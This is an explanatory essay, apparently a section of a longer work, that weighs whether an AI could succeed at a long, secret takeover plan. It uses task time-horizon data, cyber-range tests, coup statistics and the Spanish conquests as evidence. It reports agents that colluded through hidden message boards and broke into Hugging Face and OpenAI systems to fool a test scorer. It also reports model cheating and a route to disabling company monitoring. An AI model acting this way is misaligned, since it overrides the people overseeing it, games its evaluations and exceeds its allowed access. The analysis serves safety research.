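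The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for an AI. An AI can therefore move from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured partly on short tasks may be a poor guide to how quickly AIs progress on long ones.

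*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

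Takeover plans would surely need judgement as well as code, so results from ordinary work may be a better guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents working alone on the company's own research completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. Even in October, they failed more than half the time on tasks far shorter than the 16 hours that METR gave for Mythos Preview.

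Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and by a growing margin. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score them.

However, OpenAI's figures do not support a constant failure rate. By Ord's squaring rule, doubling the length of a task should have cut October's 46% success rate to 21%, but the agents succeeded 35% of the time. The most likely reason is that research involves very different kinds of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A long plan could therefore still have a fair chance if it consisted mostly of work that AI does well, though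 a single step that AI does badly could stop even a short plan.

In all these tests, the agent can run its code, read the error message and try again within the same task without penalty, so its success rate includes many recoveries from errors. If defenders were watching for the agent, some of those errors would count as failed tries with a *d* above zero. Time horizons therefore overstate how long a plan an AI could carry out in secret, though nobody knows by how much.

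### Tries that fail for the same reason

The table of second and third tries applies only if the tries are independent. But if an AI fails a step because it lacks the ability, it will probably fail the next try too.

METR's results suggest that this often happens. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would complete 50% of all the tasks on the first try, 58% within two tries and at most 67% however many tries it had. If each try instead had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, it would complete 75% within two tries and 99.9% within ten.

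Zhao cites two other signs that an AI's runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's runs at a task ended the same way, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. The task length at which an AI has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is only about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which it has an even chance of succeeding once. It would be four times shorter if the runs were independent and the failure rate were constant.

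Zhao also tries to use such repeated runs to determine whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. In METR's older data, it seems that either the five leading models do, or difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing. Zhao says the data can't verify the method's assumptions. The finding that repeated runs agree is more solid than this interpretation of it.

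Persistent failures could ruin the 20-step plan. If the AI can never do one step in ten, its chance of completing all 20 is at most 0.9²⁰, or 12%, no matter how often it tries or how well it hides.

### Changing the plan along the way

The 12% applies only to an AI that follows a fixed plan. If every step had one alternative, which the AI was just as likely to be unable to do, it would be unable to do either only 1% of the time. Its chance of completing all 20 steps would rise to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The objection that an AI would work around a step it couldn't compute is therefore strong, provided that the alternatives fail independently. If both relied on fooling the same official, for example, they would fail together.

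Replanning also reduces computation. If each of 20 steps can turn out in two ways, a script for every case must cover 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of events. A planner that waits for each result before choosing its next move handles only the sequence that occurs. Chess programs work this way. They search some way ahead, estimate how good the resulting positions are, make one move and then start again.

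Replanning weakens the claim that long plans are the hardest, but doesn't refute it. The traveller studied by Condon and colleagues may change route after every road failure, yet estimating the best chance of arrival is still PSPACE-hard in the worst case. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can also make a commitment it can't undo. For example, an AI that spent all its money on one data centre couldn't recover by replanning if the police closed the building.

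AI agents have become better at adapting to their mistakes. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, this and greater reliability seem to be the main causes of the growth in time horizons. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of agents at work and found that newer models were much less likely to repeat a failed action. But the agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

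Replanning helps an AI only if it can tell that something has gone wrong, and in a conflict with people it often couldn't. It can check whether a program runs, but an official who has stopped answering messages might be busy, suspicious or already talking to the police. Defenders can also deceive it. A security team that finds an intruder sometimes leaves it alone and watches, so that the intruder thinks its attempt has succeeded. The defenders are replanning too, and they need to discover only one of the AI's mistakes to change what it faces at every later step.

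### Thousands of attempts at a takeover

An AI could also fail at a whole takeover and start again. The physicist allowed that a plan with a 0.01% chance of destroying humanity might exist. A single attempt would hardly ever work, but the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

This reaches 50% at about 6,900 attempts. For a plan with a 1% chance, 69 would be enough.

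Attempts of this kind are unlikely to stay secret, so each failure could end the AI's campaign. By the same formula as before, an AI whose plan has a 0.01% chance of working would have an even chance of eventually succeeding only if each failure had no more than about a 0.01% chance of ending the campaign. If that chance were 1%, the AI would succeed only about 1% of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

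Warnings can protect people even if they never catch the AI. Suppose that each failure leads to slightly better defences, which reduce the next attempt's chance of success by 1% of its current value. The chances then add up to no more than

0.0001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%

An endless series of attempts would be less dangerous than a single attempt with a 2% chance of success. This holds only if the defenders learn something from each one and no single failure does so much damage that they can't.

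The attempts could come from many AIs, built by different developers over many years. Each might make one or two attempts, and deleting one AI wouldn't stop the others. But one AI's failure could put the defenders on guard against all of them. Copies of the same AI would also tend to choose similar plans with the same flaws, so 6,900 copies might have little more chance of success than one.

### First critical tries

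People who worry about AI often say that humanity has to make AI safe on the "first critical try". *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties this phrase to the first time, if there is one, when AIs have a decisive advantage over humanity. If AIs in that position turn out to want power, people won't get another chance to correct the error.

Before then, people can learn from failures they survive. Carlsmith says they might catch AIs trying to take over and learn from that. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by first practising in similar enough but less dangerous situations. He thinks a central part of the worry about AI is that this kind of practice may be impossible. An AI that behaves well while people can still stop it may behave differently once they can't.

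If the defenders would delete an AI after one open failure, it too must succeed on its first serious takeover attempt, and it can't test how they would react beforehand.

Whether people or AIs learn more from repeated attempts depends on when AIs start trying. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a LessWrong post, quotes Sam Marks as saying that AIs may begin to deceive people before they can do so competently, which would give people "some chances to iterate". An AI that had to act early because it expected its developers to replace it might provide such a chance, but a patient AI that could judge its own odds well would not.

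GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a small example of incompetent misbehaviour that people could study. OpenAI's own monitoring caught it, and The Decoder reports that METR found its obviousness somewhat reassuring, because more serious problems would probably come to light too. But METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers who see fewer failures can't tell from that alone whether the AI is trying less often or *d* in the formula has fallen.

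## What real operations by AI agents and by people show

METR's tasks measure how often an AI fails when nobody is looking for its mistakes. Simulated attacks on company networks are more like a takeover plan, because the AI has to complete a long chain of steps in a system meant to keep it out.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulation called The Last Ones. An AI starts with access to a company's network and has to take over all of it in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and that no earlier model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version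 of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, step reliability would have risen from about 96.3% (0.3^(1/32)) to about 98.4% (0.6^(1/32)). This gain of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the chance of finishing. Ten runs per version is a very small sample, though. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the newer version would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs in a second simulation, which the older one couldn't complete, and this is better evidence of progress.

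Some steps were probably harder than others. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success, runs would average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, compared with about 12 expected at a constant success rate. A few hard steps late in the attack probably stopped most of the failed runs.

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the AI faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so *d* in the detection formula was zero. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. In July 2026, AISI's simulations still had no active defenders.

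AISI's next test, Zero Energy, was much harder. The simulated company had strong access controls and automated protection on its computers, and the designers hadn't planted a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

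The jump from no successes to only successes fits METR's finding that an AI tends to either pass or fail a given task consistently. It also shows that a step may be tractable even if the best current model can't do it. AISI's experts wrongly assumed otherwise about a test they had designed.

Even so, Zero Energy was far from a defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits:

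- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.
- An error in the setup let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended.
- AISI had turned off one of the network's standard protections for technical reasons, and had disabled the models' own safeguards.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

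According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

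### The same attack with a defender present

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could strengthen the computers, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. The table gives the results for the best defence they tried on each network.

| Simulated network | Attacker's success without a defender | With an AI defender |
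|---|---|---|
| Small test network, 6 computers | 100% of targets | 0% |
| Larger test network, 30 computers | 100% of targets | 0% |
| Military intelligence network | all 16 computers | 0 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 computers | about 6 of 13 |

This is some of the most direct evidence for the sceptics. An attack that was adequate against an undefended network failed completely against three of the four defended ones, and on the company network the defender also slowed it threefold. The defender didn't always need to be as capable as the attacker. A smaller AI that was almost useless at attacking defended several of the networks as well as a leading model did.

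On the company network, however, the smaller AI failed. It detected the intruder ten times faster than the leading model had, but it didn't replace stolen passwords and it locked itself out of its own systems. The attacker took 11 of the 13 computers, as many as with no defender, so detecting the attack early didn't make up for responding badly.

The experiment also favoured the defence in some ways. In one arrangement, the defender had full control of every computer from the start, which few real security teams have. Attacks on the two test networks lasted only an hour, so the attacker could not wait for the defender to make a mistake. Most of the researchers work for two companies in the field, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

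Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that AI is improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% success at finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 52% for evasion, up from 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If this pattern continued, *s* in the detection formula would rise while *d* stayed high, and long secret plans would remain difficult.

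### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many of them had impossible tasks. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

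The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with the help of its own AI. Hugging Face later estimated that the agents were inside for about two and a half days, and it recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the wider operation.

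They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. According to its account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym.

The agents' plan was far from optimal. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they assumed that OpenAI's automated scorer would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Hundreds of them broke into another company, mainly to find out how to fool this check. METR believes that OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

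An AI can therefore have an adequate plan without recognising it, as Barak and Edelman's doubts about judging strategy would suggest. Yet agents that badly misunderstood their situation still got into a real company's internal systems, so defenders can't rely on confusion to keep an attacker out.

The attack's short duration is also an unreliable measure of the defence. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know. These runs included every central coordinator METR identified, so activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut the agents off. The agents also did better against their own developer, OpenAI. They had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since at least May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's systems after they lost access to Hugging Face.

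AISI had its own incident on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The alert led AISI to discover unauthorised activity by agents it was testing. Both incidents were discovered because somebody was watching for intrusions, and AISI's simulations left out this kind of monitoring.

Success at such a narrow goal is weak evidence about a takeover. The agents needed only a way into one company, and most of them lost little if they failed, because many already believed their tasks were impossible. They didn't have to keep control of anything, defeat people who were trying to remove them, or obtain their own computers and electricity. OpenAI paid for their computing throughout and had switched off the filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions.

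The incident is better evidence on whether AIs would cooperate, as Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes they would. More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. But about 95% of the attackers were copies of a single model, and they were all trying to fool the same scorer. Their cooperation doesn't show that AIs with conflicting aims, or from rival companies, would work together. The records were also too long for people to read, so METR had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

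Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating by AI agents known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to run a secret operation inside an AI company within six months. They might then disable the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and eventually control the company's research while governments come to depend on its AI.

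Cotra's route needs no new weapon, and it avoids many of the steps that the physicist thought would fail, because the company would supply the computers and build the more capable AIs. But the agents would have to go undiscovered for a long time. To have an even chance of staying hidden for 180 days, they would have to keep the daily chance of discovery below about 0.4%. The agents at Hugging Face fell far short of that, but Cotra points out that they wanted to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. The incident therefore shows that the cooperation she describes is possible, but not whether the agents could have kept it secret.

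### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

No AI has tried to take over a country, but small groups of people have. Kokotajlo argues in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by 1521 the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal great power over trade in the Indian Ocean.

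Kokotajlo stresses that the invaders had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not enormously so. They knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. He concludes that an AI might take over from a similarly weak starting position.

Cortés's plan was not near-optimal. In June 1520 he had to flee Tenochtitlan by night and lost hundreds of men. He survived and could try again because the people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in, and the Aztecs couldn't destroy his remaining force. While he was preparing to return, smallpox killed a large share of the city's defenders.

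Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), dispute the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered an empire. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, alongside tens of thousands of indigenous allies. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and Atahualpa had just won the civil war over the succession. Pizarro then found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered. Even so, an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

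Local allies weaken the comparison less than they seem to, since an AI might also recruit people or exploit their conflicts. Disease is a stronger objection, because an AI couldn't count on an epidemic arriving at the right moment and would have to create one to get the same help. Afonso's victories avoid this objection because he won without a disease that spared his own side. But he was capturing ports that he could supply and defend by sea, which is much easier than conquering the states inland.

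The three men are also examples chosen from conquerors who succeeded. In 1517, Maya warriors killed about half of the roughly 110 men on Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's expedition to Yucatán. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, and he lost Goa within months before recapturing it. Three successes show that such conquests are possible, but calculating an attacker's chances requires counting the failures too.

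These cases suggest that an adequate plan can be enough, but the defenders were divided and poorly informed. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler and used a similar plan against Atahualpa, who probably knew nothing about that earlier seizure. Today a government attacked in this way could warn others within hours, although the warning would help only if they believed it and had a defence ready.

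### How often coups succeed

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), recorded 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its leader illegally. They counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. By that standard, 227 succeeded, or just under 50%.

Few coup plans can have been close to optimal, because plotters work in secret, have little chance to rehearse, and can't be certain who will join them. If a plan needs a 0.5 chance of success to be adequate, the average coup attempt roughly qualifies.

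However, plotters tend to act when the leader is abroad or unpopular, or when they think the army will support them, so a coup at a random time would probably fail more often. The dataset also leaves out plots that never became open attempts. Suppose 100 groups start planning a coup, the authorities catch 40, another 20 give up, and half of the remaining 40 succeed. The recorded success rate would be 50%, but only 20% of the plots would have worked. An AI deciding whether to begin a secret plan would need to know the lower figure.

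Coup plotters usually have a position inside the state, which an AI may lack. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is largely a contest to convince the rest of the army that one side has already won. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Senior commanders are better placed to create that impression, and their coups succeed more often than those of junior officers. A small group can win such a contest without overpowering anybody, as long as the potential defenders don't resist.

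An AI that ran a country's military communications might be well placed to create the same impression. An AI with no official role would be more like an outsider with a clever plan. The coup record is therefore most relevant to the possibility that people give AIs authority and later face a takeover.

Holding power in one country for seven days is also far short of a decisive advantage over humanity. If an AI had to win coups in 20 countries, each with an independent 50% chance, it would succeed in all of them about once in a million tries. It might need only one or two powerful states, though, and each victory could make the next one easier. Most of the recorded coups were in poorer and less stable countries, so the overall rate is weak evidence about the strongest states. The hardliners who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed within three days.

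### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined a more extreme goal, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human existence. Using published research and advice from RAND specialists, they examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They didn't estimate how likely any of the three was.

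They considered a nuclear war very unlikely to kill everyone, however terrible it was. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease or by extreme changes to the climate, but thought that either would be immensely difficult to bring about. An AI would need four things:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control over important physical systems;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid discovery;
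4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The main obstacle to killing everyone is that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. An attacker would then have to find the survivors or make the places where they lived uninhabitable, so a plan that works almost everywhere isn't adequate for this goal.

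A decisive advantage doesn't require killing everyone. An AI that left people alive could pay or force them to run its power stations, so it might not need to be able to maintain them itself. RAND's evidence that extinction is difficult is therefore weaker evidence that takeover is difficult.

Some of the requirements would still apply to an AI seeking a decisive advantage. It would need influence over physical systems, and it would have to deceive people or survive being discovered. It would also have to keep its own computers working throughout the conflict. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon's scenarios do not test whether an AI could meet these requirements against people resisting with their own AI.
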